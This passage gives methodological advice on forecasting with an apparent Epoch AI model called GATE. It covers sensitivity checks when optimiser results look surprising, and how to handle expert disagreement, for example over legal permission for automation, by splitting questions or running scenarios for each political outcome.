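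A surprising result from a complicated model may come from the software. GATE searches for the best investment plan by trial and improvement and doesn't always find it. Epoch AI suggests changing the parameters slightly to see whether the result changes a lot. If moving a delay from 2 years to 2.1 shifts the forecast by five years, the analyst should suspect the calculation before concluding that the delay matters that much.

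More elicitation also won't necessarily reduce a large difference in the table. Suppose the panel's lawyers disagree about permission because one is thinking of doctors and another of accountants. Asking about each occupation separately, with lawyers who know the relevant rules, could narrow the range considerably. If they disagree because the answer depends on who wins the next two elections, more questions probably won't narrow it. In that case, it would be more useful to run the model separately for each political outcome and spend the experts' remaining time on adoption.
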